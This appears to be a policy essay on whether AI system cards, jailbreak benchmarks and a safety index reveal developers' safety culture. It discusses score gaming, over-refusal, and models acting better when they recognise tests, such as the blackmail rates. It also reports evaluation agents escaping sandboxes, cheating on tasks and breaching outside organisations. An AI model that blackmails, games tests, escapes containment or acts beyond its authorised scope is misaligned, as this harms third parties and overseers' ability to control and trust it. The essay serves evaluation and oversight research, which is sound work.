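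Documentation habits seem to differ by company. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The number of safety terms in a model's card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity (R squared below 0.01) but varied systematically by developer. *ES-Trace* (2026) found a similar pattern in 26 cards for models that write code, where disclosure about ethical sourcing differed mainly between model families. Both results could come from developers reusing a template, so this consistency is no better evidence of safety culture than a consistent writing style would be.

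### Long cards and chosen tests

Length is a poor measure of a system card, because six pages that gave the number of attempts and the failures would be more useful than 200 pages that left them out. A card gets longer when it covers more versions of a model, and an awkward result is easier to overlook in a long card. A card can also mention bias, weapons and privacy without reporting a single test. In Chae and colleagues' count, cards from Meta and Google contained relatively many safety terms, yet the transparency index gave Meta one point out of ten on risks and mitigations and Google three, though the two studies covered different models.

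Completeness scores avoid some of this, but they don't measure how good the tests were. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present high completeness as evidence of rigorous testing. A company could get full marks on the seven items by fully describing an easy test.

Even two complete cards may not be comparable, because each company chooses its own tests. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included some version of the same virology test, but only Google gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Companies also choose which product the card describes. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the AI agents in an index had their own system card. The other developers may have documented the underlying model but not the tools and memory that an agent adds.

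Comparing a company's new card with its previous one avoids some of these problems. If a test disappears, the company may have replaced it with a harder one or dropped it after a bad result, and a good card would include the reason. To make comparisons between companies possible, developers would have to agree on a common set of tests and let outsiders run them. The results would then no longer depend on the card.

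### When the law requires a card

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It also requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. In the EU, companies can voluntarily sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. Much of that information goes to the regulator, so a company can meet its European duties and still publish a system card with little detail.

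Such laws change the evidence. Suppose, for example, that an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have a strong or a weak safety culture.

| What the observer sees | Share of strong cultures | Share of weak cultures | Chance of a strong culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card on time, no law | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| No card on time, no law | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Card on time, with a law | 99.5% | 95% | 51% |
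| No card on time, with a law | 0.5% | 5% | 9% |

Once the law requires system cards, publishing one on time reveals almost nothing about a developer's safety culture, much like passing a jailbreak test that nearly every developer passes. A missing card becomes stronger evidence of a poor safety culture, because the company has ignored a legal duty. The most useful differences between companies are then in what they publish beyond the legal minimum. For a large developer, the minimum under SB 53 includes stating that outsiders took part in testing, and this statement earns 1 point on the scheme above. Naming the testers and publishing their criticisms earns 2 points and is still mostly voluntary.

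The law doesn't apply to every developer. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as 10²⁵ computing operations in training for the EU's rules and 10²⁶ for California's. A company that publishes a full card for a model below both thresholds is giving a kind of voluntary evidence that larger companies no longer can.

There is little evidence yet of how the laws affect quality. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more in areas such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it with the same indicators would show whether companies improved only on what the law requires.

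Penalties may also make companies more guarded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less, and many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. A precise promise, such as to delay a launch if a named test goes badly, is therefore better evidence than it was when companies could break it without legal risk.

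Developers could also report on how they build their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests publishing the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and acknowledges that the figure could reveal gaps in oversight. A developer under pressure to move quickly would be tempted to let that proportion fall, and outsiders could see whether it did if the figure were published regularly.

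## What happens when developers aim at the scores

Any published score that affects a company's reputation gives its staff a reason to improve the score itself. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A jailbreak score becomes less informative when developers find easier ways to improve it than building a model that is hard to misuse.

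A safety score can improve while safety stays the same in at least four ways:

- The developer trains the model on the public test, or on material very like it.
- The developer makes the model refuse more of everything.
- The developer tests many versions, or runs many tests, and publishes the best result.
- The model recognises tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary use.

None of these requires dishonesty. Engineers who must lower a failure rate before a launch will try whatever lowers it, and a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

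### Training on the public test

Wang and colleagues found a likely case while building the jailbreak test for their audit. They first used a single role-play prompt, well known since 2023, and 11 of 22 models refused every request under it. When they averaged the results over three published prompts, no model had a perfect score, so each of those 11 models complied with at least one request under the other two prompts. The first prompt may simply be weak, but it is also the one developers were most likely to have trained against.

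Blocking a famous jailbreak is worthwhile because many attackers will try it first. But after the developer blocks it, the model's score on that jailbreak is weak evidence of how the model would handle others. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of their attacks for this reason.

Training can also raise a score by teaching a skill that the product doesn't use. *R-Judge* (2024), which introduced the test of judging agents' records, reports that fine-tuning models on safety judgements improved their results significantly, while simple changes to the prompt did not. A developer could therefore raise its R-Judge score by training its model to judge records, without changing how its own agents behave.

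The best measurement of how much this kind of training can raise scores comes from a test of capability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model with the same training budget but different amounts of data from the voting site LMArena. As the share of LMArena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its results on other tasks improved little.

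Arena, which runs the site, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would work on its live leaderboard. That is fair, but many safety tests have the same format as ArenaHard, so the experiment is probably more relevant to them than to the leaderboard.

### Refusing everything

R-Judge also shows how a scoring rule can reward a model that makes no distinctions at all. Its official score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of records the model calls unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

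F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of all the records that are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 (1.054 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent.

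Llama-3.1-8B came close to the "always unsafe" policy. It recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless, and its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. The best model at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, got 97 percent of them right and had an F1 of 0.702. F1 hardly separates the two models because it doesn't directly count harmless records that are correctly identified. Balanced accuracy does count them, and on that measure o3-mini scored 0.76, Llama-3.1-8B 0.52 and the "always unsafe" policy 0.50.

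Always answering "unsafe" earns a higher score as the share of harmful items grows. If 90 percent of the records were unsafe, it would score 0.95. Jailbreak tests like FAR.AI's, which contain only harmful requests, are the extreme case.

In early 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported that on requests combining text and images, GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers and the older o1 scored 0.96. For avoiding refusals of harmless requests, o1 again scored 0.96, but GPT-4.5 scored only 0.31. A reader who saw only the safety scores would rank GPT-4.5 first. OpenAI published both sets of scores and calls getting the boundary between answering and refusing right an ongoing challenge, so there is no reason to suspect it of gaming the test.

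### Publishing the best of many results

Capability leaderboards provide the best documented precedent for selective reporting. Singh and colleagues analysed two million LMArena votes and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

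Picking the best of several versions raises the expected score even if all of them are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution,

expected best score = average + c × standard deviation

where c is about 1.5 for ten versions and 1.9 for twenty. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two sizes for it, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. More versions should bring a bigger gain, so the two figures can't rest on the same assumptions. Arena points out that the size depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose to simulate. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52 percent.

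The researchers also tested this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is only noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company still gains an advantage if it can test twice and publish only the higher score.

Arena's better reply is that users keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck soon fades. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Any difference between the versions that remains after that is real, at least in what voters like. Most safety tests have no such correction. If a developer runs its jailbreak test once on each of ten candidates and publishes the best result, the published figure will partly reflect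 luck unless somebody repeats the test.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Meta went further in April 2025, when the version of Llama 4 it submitted to the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that score differences between models are often marginal.

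heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". The episode is weak evidence about Meta's safety culture, since it concerned how pleasant the model was to talk to. But a company could do the same with a safety test by sending the tester a stricter version than its customers get.

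### xAI's figures for Grok 4.5

Selection can also make a developer's own safety figures differ greatly from an outsider's. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that under "intense adversarial pressure" the model complied with 0.73 percent of the requests it should have refused. FAR.AI tested the model the week the card came out and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

| | xAI's test | FAR.AI's test |
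|---|---|---|
| Requests | Prompts the model should refuse; number not given | 360, on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Attacks | A "broad, continuously updated set"; number not given | 1,500 |
| What the result counts | Prompts answered, as a share of all prompts | Attacks that work on more than 75 percent of a domain's requests |
| Result | 0.73 percent | 448 universal jailbreaks |

The two results measure different things, and an average can hide a lot of successful attacks. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on five equally large domains. Forty-eight of them work on three quarters of the requests in one domain each, and nothing else ever works. The average success rate is then

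48 × 0.75 / (1,000 × 5) = 0.72 percent

So a developer could report a figure like xAI's even if about 48 of 1,000 jailbreaks worked universally, and an attacker would use one of those 48.

Averaging can't explain the whole gap, though. FAR.AI's red-teamer found that 77 percent of the hand-assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, which implies an average success rate of at least 12 percent. xAI's attacks must have been much less effective against Grok 4.5, unless xAI used a much stricter grader or requests that were much easier to refuse.

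The most likely reason is that xAI fixes the failures its own test finds. The card describes the remaining failures as cases to monitor and patch. A responsible developer should do this, but it also means the score on xAI's test set will fall towards zero whether or not the model resists attacks xAI hasn't thought of.

xAI's earlier card for Grok 4.1 has a sign of this. In thinking mode, the model answered fewer harmful requests with a user's jailbreak than without one, probably because it had learned to recognise those jailbreaks. xAI tested Grok 4.20 with single-message templates, but has since broadened the test to include conversations and recently discovered techniques.

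The two organisations' figures for plain requests are easier to reconcile. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous radiological and nuclear questions, so it answered about 2.1 percent. FAR.AI got a usable answer to seven of its 36 technical requests in that domain, or 19 percent, but it sent each request ten times and counted any that succeeded once. If every attempt had an independent 2.1 percent chance of success, the share that succeeded at least once would be

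1 − 0.979¹⁰ ≈ 19 percent

The match is partly luck. The same method, applied to xAI's chemistry figure of 96.7 percent, would predict about ten answered requests out of 36, but FAR.AI found only eight in the other four domains combined. Still, two published rates can differ ninefold solely because the testers count differently.

The card omits two figures that readers would need to judge the 0.73 percent, the number of attacks and the success rate of the best one. xAI could have published both, though nothing here suggests bad faith.

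### Models that recognise a test

In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the time when it concluded it was being tested.

The overall result of such a test depends on s, the share of runs in which the model concludes that it is being tested:

measured rate = s × 6.5% + (1 − s) × 55.1%

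If s rises from 20 to 80 percent, the measured rate falls from 45 to 16 percent. A developer could then report that blackmail had fallen by almost two thirds, even though its model had only become better at spotting artificial scenarios. Training on many such scenarios is a natural response to a bad result, and it might have this effect.

These figures don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the runs in which the model became suspicious may have differed in other ways. Models also probably recognise tests more often than they mention them. AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning, and they could leave out their suspicions too.

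Newer models may be better or worse than Claude Opus 4 at recognising tests, so each misalignment score needs its own measurement of s. Testers can check whether the behaviour changes when they make the scenario more realistic, or report separate rates for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test, as Anthropic did. A developer that publishes the less flattering of those two rates gives better evidence of its priorities than one that publishes only the average.

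### Tests that are harder to game

Withholding test questions makes it harder for developers to train on them. FAR.AI deliberately held back some of its attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. UK AISI describes a paper in which Canada's AI safety institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details to avoid misuse and contamination.

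An attack that testers keep unpublished doesn't stay secret for long, because they have to send it to the developer's servers to use it. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models to LMArena can collect all the test prompts that reach them. Private safety tests have the same weakness unless the developer agrees not to keep or study the prompts.

Changing a test's questions regularly helps keep developers from aiming at them, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models and attacks appear. But scores from different dates are then no longer comparable, and developers can still aim at whatever stays the same, such as the test's format. LMArena's users write new prompts every day, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Similarly, if a jailbreak test changed its wording each month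 but always covered the same five domains, a developer could still raise its score by working on those five and neglecting a sixth.

Paired harmless requests, like those in Fortress, are the best protection against blanket refusal, but only if the developer publishes the results for both the harmful and the harmless requests. The Grok 4.5 card mentions that paired harmless prompts guard against over-refusal. It gives a refusal rate for harmless requests only in its cybersecurity test, not alongside its headline figures for weapons and jailbreaks.

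Changing the test does less to prevent selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. A safety tester could also publish every result permanently, so that developers who request a test can't withdraw the result after seeing it.

### Who pays the testers

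Most of these remedies depend on outside testers, some of which, such as Gray Swan, also sell services to AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many testers are small organisations, which puts them at risk of depending financially on AI companies.

Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and governments. The paper recommends specifications for red teaming and protocols for auditing, and it is unusually frank in acknowledging that adopting them could expand the market for Irregular's services. Because the paper discloses this interest, readers can allow for it, but they can't know what the paper would have recommended without it.

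A commercial tie can bias results in either direction. A company that sells filters, as Cisco does, benefits when models look insecure. A contractor that hopes for repeat business from a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, or at least to report bad results privately.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for testers who work inside a developer. These testers should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the outcome. The paper also describes the drawbacks of stricter conditions. Replacing the testers regularly means new ones have to learn the developer's systems from the start, and excluding everyone who has ever had ties to an AI company would be impractical.

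Some testers have already adopted written rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before their release, follows a standard that it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. It has also published its own reports on models such as GPT-5.5, independently of the developer. These independent reports matter more than the standard, which the testers wrote for themselves, because a tester that can publish without the developer's approval can report bad results, and readers can check whether it has reported any.

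If testers also published lists of their clients, readers could compare each client's results from the tester it pays with its results from testers it doesn't pay. Consistently better results from the paid tester would suggest either lenient scoring or early access to the attacks.

### When aiming at a test makes models safer

Aiming at a test can be beneficial. LMArena's operators argued that it is "a positive thing" if testing before release helps companies build models that people prefer, according to The Decoder. The argument is stronger for safety. FAR.AI hopes that its leaderboard will turn security into "a race worth winning". If xAI added filters only to improve its rank, and those filters stopped someone from getting help with a chemical weapon, the public would still be safer.

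Whether this happens depends on the easiest way to pass the test. FAR.AI drew its 1,000 random attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, so a developer can't block them one by one and has to deal with the underlying techniques. R-Judge takes much less effort, since a model can get a middling score by calling everything unsafe. Even a good test can do harm if developers move staff from worse dangers that it doesn't cover to the ones it does.

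Even when aiming at a test makes models safer, it weakens the test as evidence of safety culture, because careless companies fix their models too. Pressure from big customers has the same effect.

An unannounced test could still reveal differences between developers whose models score the same on a known one. Suppose two developers' models each fail 2 percent of the time on a well-known jailbreak test. A tester then tries a kind of harm that no leaderboard has covered, and one model fails 5 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If the models are similar in capability and purpose, the new test is much better evidence about the developers' priorities, because neither company could expect any credit for preparing for it. Developers would eventually learn to expect surprise tests too, but they could prepare reliably only by looking for dangers before anyone else asks about them.

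## Whether model results agree with other evidence about the developers

If model results reflect safety culture, they should agree with other evidence about the companies, such as who can stop a launch, how managers treat employees who raise concerns and what happens after an accident. The AI Safety Index collects much of this evidence for nine companies and ranks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in an order consistent with FAR.AI's jailbreak results. But in July 2026 the two companies at the top of both rankings disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

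### How the index works

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

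Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies. Each graded the domains they knew about, from A+ to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
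|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade of the nine. xAI came seventh, behind Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba, and ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

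The governance domain has the most to do with safety culture. It covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and whether employees can safely report concerns. The graders found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records of handling complaints didn't live up to their policies.

The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. It also can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition whose survey it didn't answer. Another gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a policy position that a careful company could reject. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according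 to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The summer edition seems to be the latest. The Future of Life Institute still listed it among the recent projects on its home page in early December 2026.

### A match that chance could produce

| Developer | Index score | Universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0 |
| Google | 2.01 | 249 |
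| xAI | 0.65 | 448 |

The two rankings don't conflict anywhere, and their rank correlation is 0.95. With only four companies, though, a match like this is not very surprising. Four names can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. Because Anthropic and OpenAI tied on jailbreaks, two of those orders fit the jailbreak results equally well, one with Anthropic first and one with OpenAI first. If the index had ranked the four companies at random, the chance of a match would have been

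2 / 24 = 1 / 12 ≈ 8 percent

Researchers usually call a result significant only if this chance is below 5 percent. Even without the tie, a perfect match would have had a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4 percent, so a comparison of four companies can only barely pass that threshold.

FAR.AI published its results later, so the graders didn't get their order from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already put the four companies in the same order the previous summer, with scores of 2.64, 2.10, 1.76 and 1.23. Fortune (2025) reported that the same three companies also led the winter edition and that xAI came fourth. The three matches aren't independent, because most of the graders and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from winter to summer 2026.

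Government pressure is another possible reason for the two perfect jailbreak results. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Claude Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the cybersecurity jailbreak that led the US government to restrict the model. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, after a preview that OpenAI had limited to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). FAR.AI tested both models the following week. But Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for the two companies' previous models either, so the government's intervention probably isn't the main explanation.

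### How much of the agreement is built in

The index depends partly on model tests. Four of the nine indicators under "current harms" are collections of safety benchmarks, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, so some agreement with FAR.AI's results is built in.

One way to check how much this matters is to leave out the whole domain and average the letter grades for the other five. For Anthropic, that gives

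(2.3 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 5 = 2.52

The same calculation gives 2.12 for OpenAI, 1.94 for Google and 0.54 for xAI, so the order doesn't change. However, the institute gave every grader all the evidence, and a good benchmark result could have led them to grade other domains more generously.

The benchmarks also allow a comparison between model results and the rest of the index for eight companies instead of four. Meta's model had no results. The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matches the companies' average grades in the other five domains.

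| Benchmark | What it tests | Best model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Six tests, including prompt injection, virology refusals and lying under pressure | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.83 |
| HELM Safety | Harmful requests, social bias and over-refusal | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max | 0.72 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other traits | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.59 |
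| AIR-Bench | Refusing requests that regulations or company policies forbid | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 0.29 |

All four correlations are positive, but with only eight companies, a correlation must be above about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The HELM correlation is also sensitive to one score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on the social bias questions, probably because it answered in the wrong format, and its published average seems to leave that score out. Including the zero would lower the correlation from 0.72 to 0.53.

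Model results match the overall grades least well for Z.ai and Alibaba. Neither has published a safety framework and both got a D− overall, yet each has the best model on one benchmark. Over-refusal may explain Z.ai's result. GLM-5.1 came first on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, but scored only 0.46 on the part of HELM that tests whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, by far the lowest score of the eight. Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.97 on that part, so over-refusal doesn't explain Alibaba's result. Alibaba may have put more work into its model than into the documents the graders looked for. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them.

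The overlap probably contributed little to xAI's low rank. On HarmBench, HELM's test of harmful requests, Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. The graders criticised xAI in this domain mainly for Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children. FAR.AI didn't test images, so on this point the index provides separate evidence about xAI.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

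On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol during the week that began two days later. OpenAI gives its account of the break-in in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the filters that protect its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access) and meant each agent to work alone. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service for installing software. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the break-in, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data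 into a public dataset.

The agents were looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Similar cheating had become more common during OpenAI's training of the research model, which had rewarded some of it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which OpenAI disclosed in its technical report.

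| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet | A team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Used the board to help them move through the network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service and evaluations resumed |
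| 8–13 July | Set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Began stopping the runs, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

One of the IAEA's questions for nuclear plants was whether managers defend a delay in restarting. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within days of the outage, before it understood how the agents had been communicating. That decision is more direct evidence about its priorities than any jailbreak score, although hindsight makes it look worse. Security teams get many alerts, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how many similar ones turned out to be harmless. It is harder to excuse the failure to tell the people handling the July outage what one team had seen in May.

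A jailbreak test of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have detected any of this. FAR.AI tested whether the public product, with its filters on, would refuse a malicious user. The Hugging Face case involved no malicious user and the filters were off, so containment depended on the network, the monitoring and the staff on call.

OpenAI's candour was mixed. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it had probably stayed silent in the days after Hugging Face's own disclosure because of poor monitoring, not secrecy. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. It didn't mention the signs its staff had seen in May and June, perhaps because the investigation hadn't found them yet, but it included them in the August report.

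OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert on 27 June and the decisions immediately after the outage, which would have been the most useful for assessing the company's safety culture.

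### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

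Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. This suggests a more ordinary failure than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out. Checking a test's settings before running it is basic work, and a company with strong safety habits should catch most such mistakes. But the damage appears to have been smaller, and Anthropic published the cases itself.

Opus 4.7 had the best average on the Center for AI Safety dashboard, which includes a test of harmful behaviour by agents in text-based games. That result did not predict how the model would behave when it could reach a real network. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June, so it does not reflect the breaches, which happened or became known after that date. The next edition will show whether graders lower the two leaders' scores because of them.

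These disclosures do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are worse at containment than their rivals. As with published findings of misaligned behaviour, a rival that has disclosed nothing may not have looked for failures. An outside inspection of each company's test environments, using the same checklist, would give a fairer comparison.

### Delays and broken promises

Both companies accepted some delay afterwards. OpenAI took the research model out of use, restricted its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and postponed large training runs. It restarted the largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

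These delays took time away from research, but they are only moderate evidence of priorities, because both companies were under intense public scrutiny and a second accident could have harmed them far more than the delays did.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No outsider had found the fault, so OpenAI could have released the model and hoped that nobody would. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which limited the lost revenue, and business customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeds its instructions.

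By December, Gray Swan's tracker had results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely cheated. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the meantime, but without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much changed.

Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its policy on pausing. It had promised to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the index's graders judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

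The argument for the change is reasonable. If a cautious company pauses alone, less cautious ones may take the lead, and the public could end up less safe. A company could believe this and still give safety a high priority. But a promise to pause is useful as evidence mainly because keeping it would be expensive, and a promise that depends on competitors is much easier to get out of.

This retreat had little visible effect on the index or the jailbreak results. Anthropic's overall index score was 2.64 in summer 2025 and 2.66 a year later, and it still had the best grade for safety frameworks, partly because its framework is more detailed than the others. Its models also remained among the hardest to jailbreak. A company can therefore keep a high position in both rankings while giving up the commitment that would have been most burdensome to keep.

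### Models that never reach the testers

Studies of released models also leave out any model that a company withholds for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose security weaknesses. Testers limited to public products could not have included Mythos then, or GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI shelved it.

Withholding a model can even make a careful company look worse. Suppose two companies each have a public model that fails 5 percent of jailbreak attempts and a new one that fails 2 percent. In internal tests, both new models sometimes break out of their sandboxes. One company withholds its new model and the other releases it. On a jailbreak leaderboard, the careful company still has a failure rate of 5 percent, while its rival now has 2 percent.

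Withholding a model doesn't always show restraint. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so it didn't give up a launch by locking the model away. It limited the preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company may also blame safety for a delay when the model is actually too expensive to run or not good enough to sell.

Researchers could partly solve this problem by keeping a public record of each developer's planned releases, including those it delayed, restricted or cancelled. For each one, the record would need the original date, the reason the company gave and whether anyone outside the company had demanded the change. Companies could still hide models they had never announced, unless employees disclosed cancelled launches or regulators required companies to report them.
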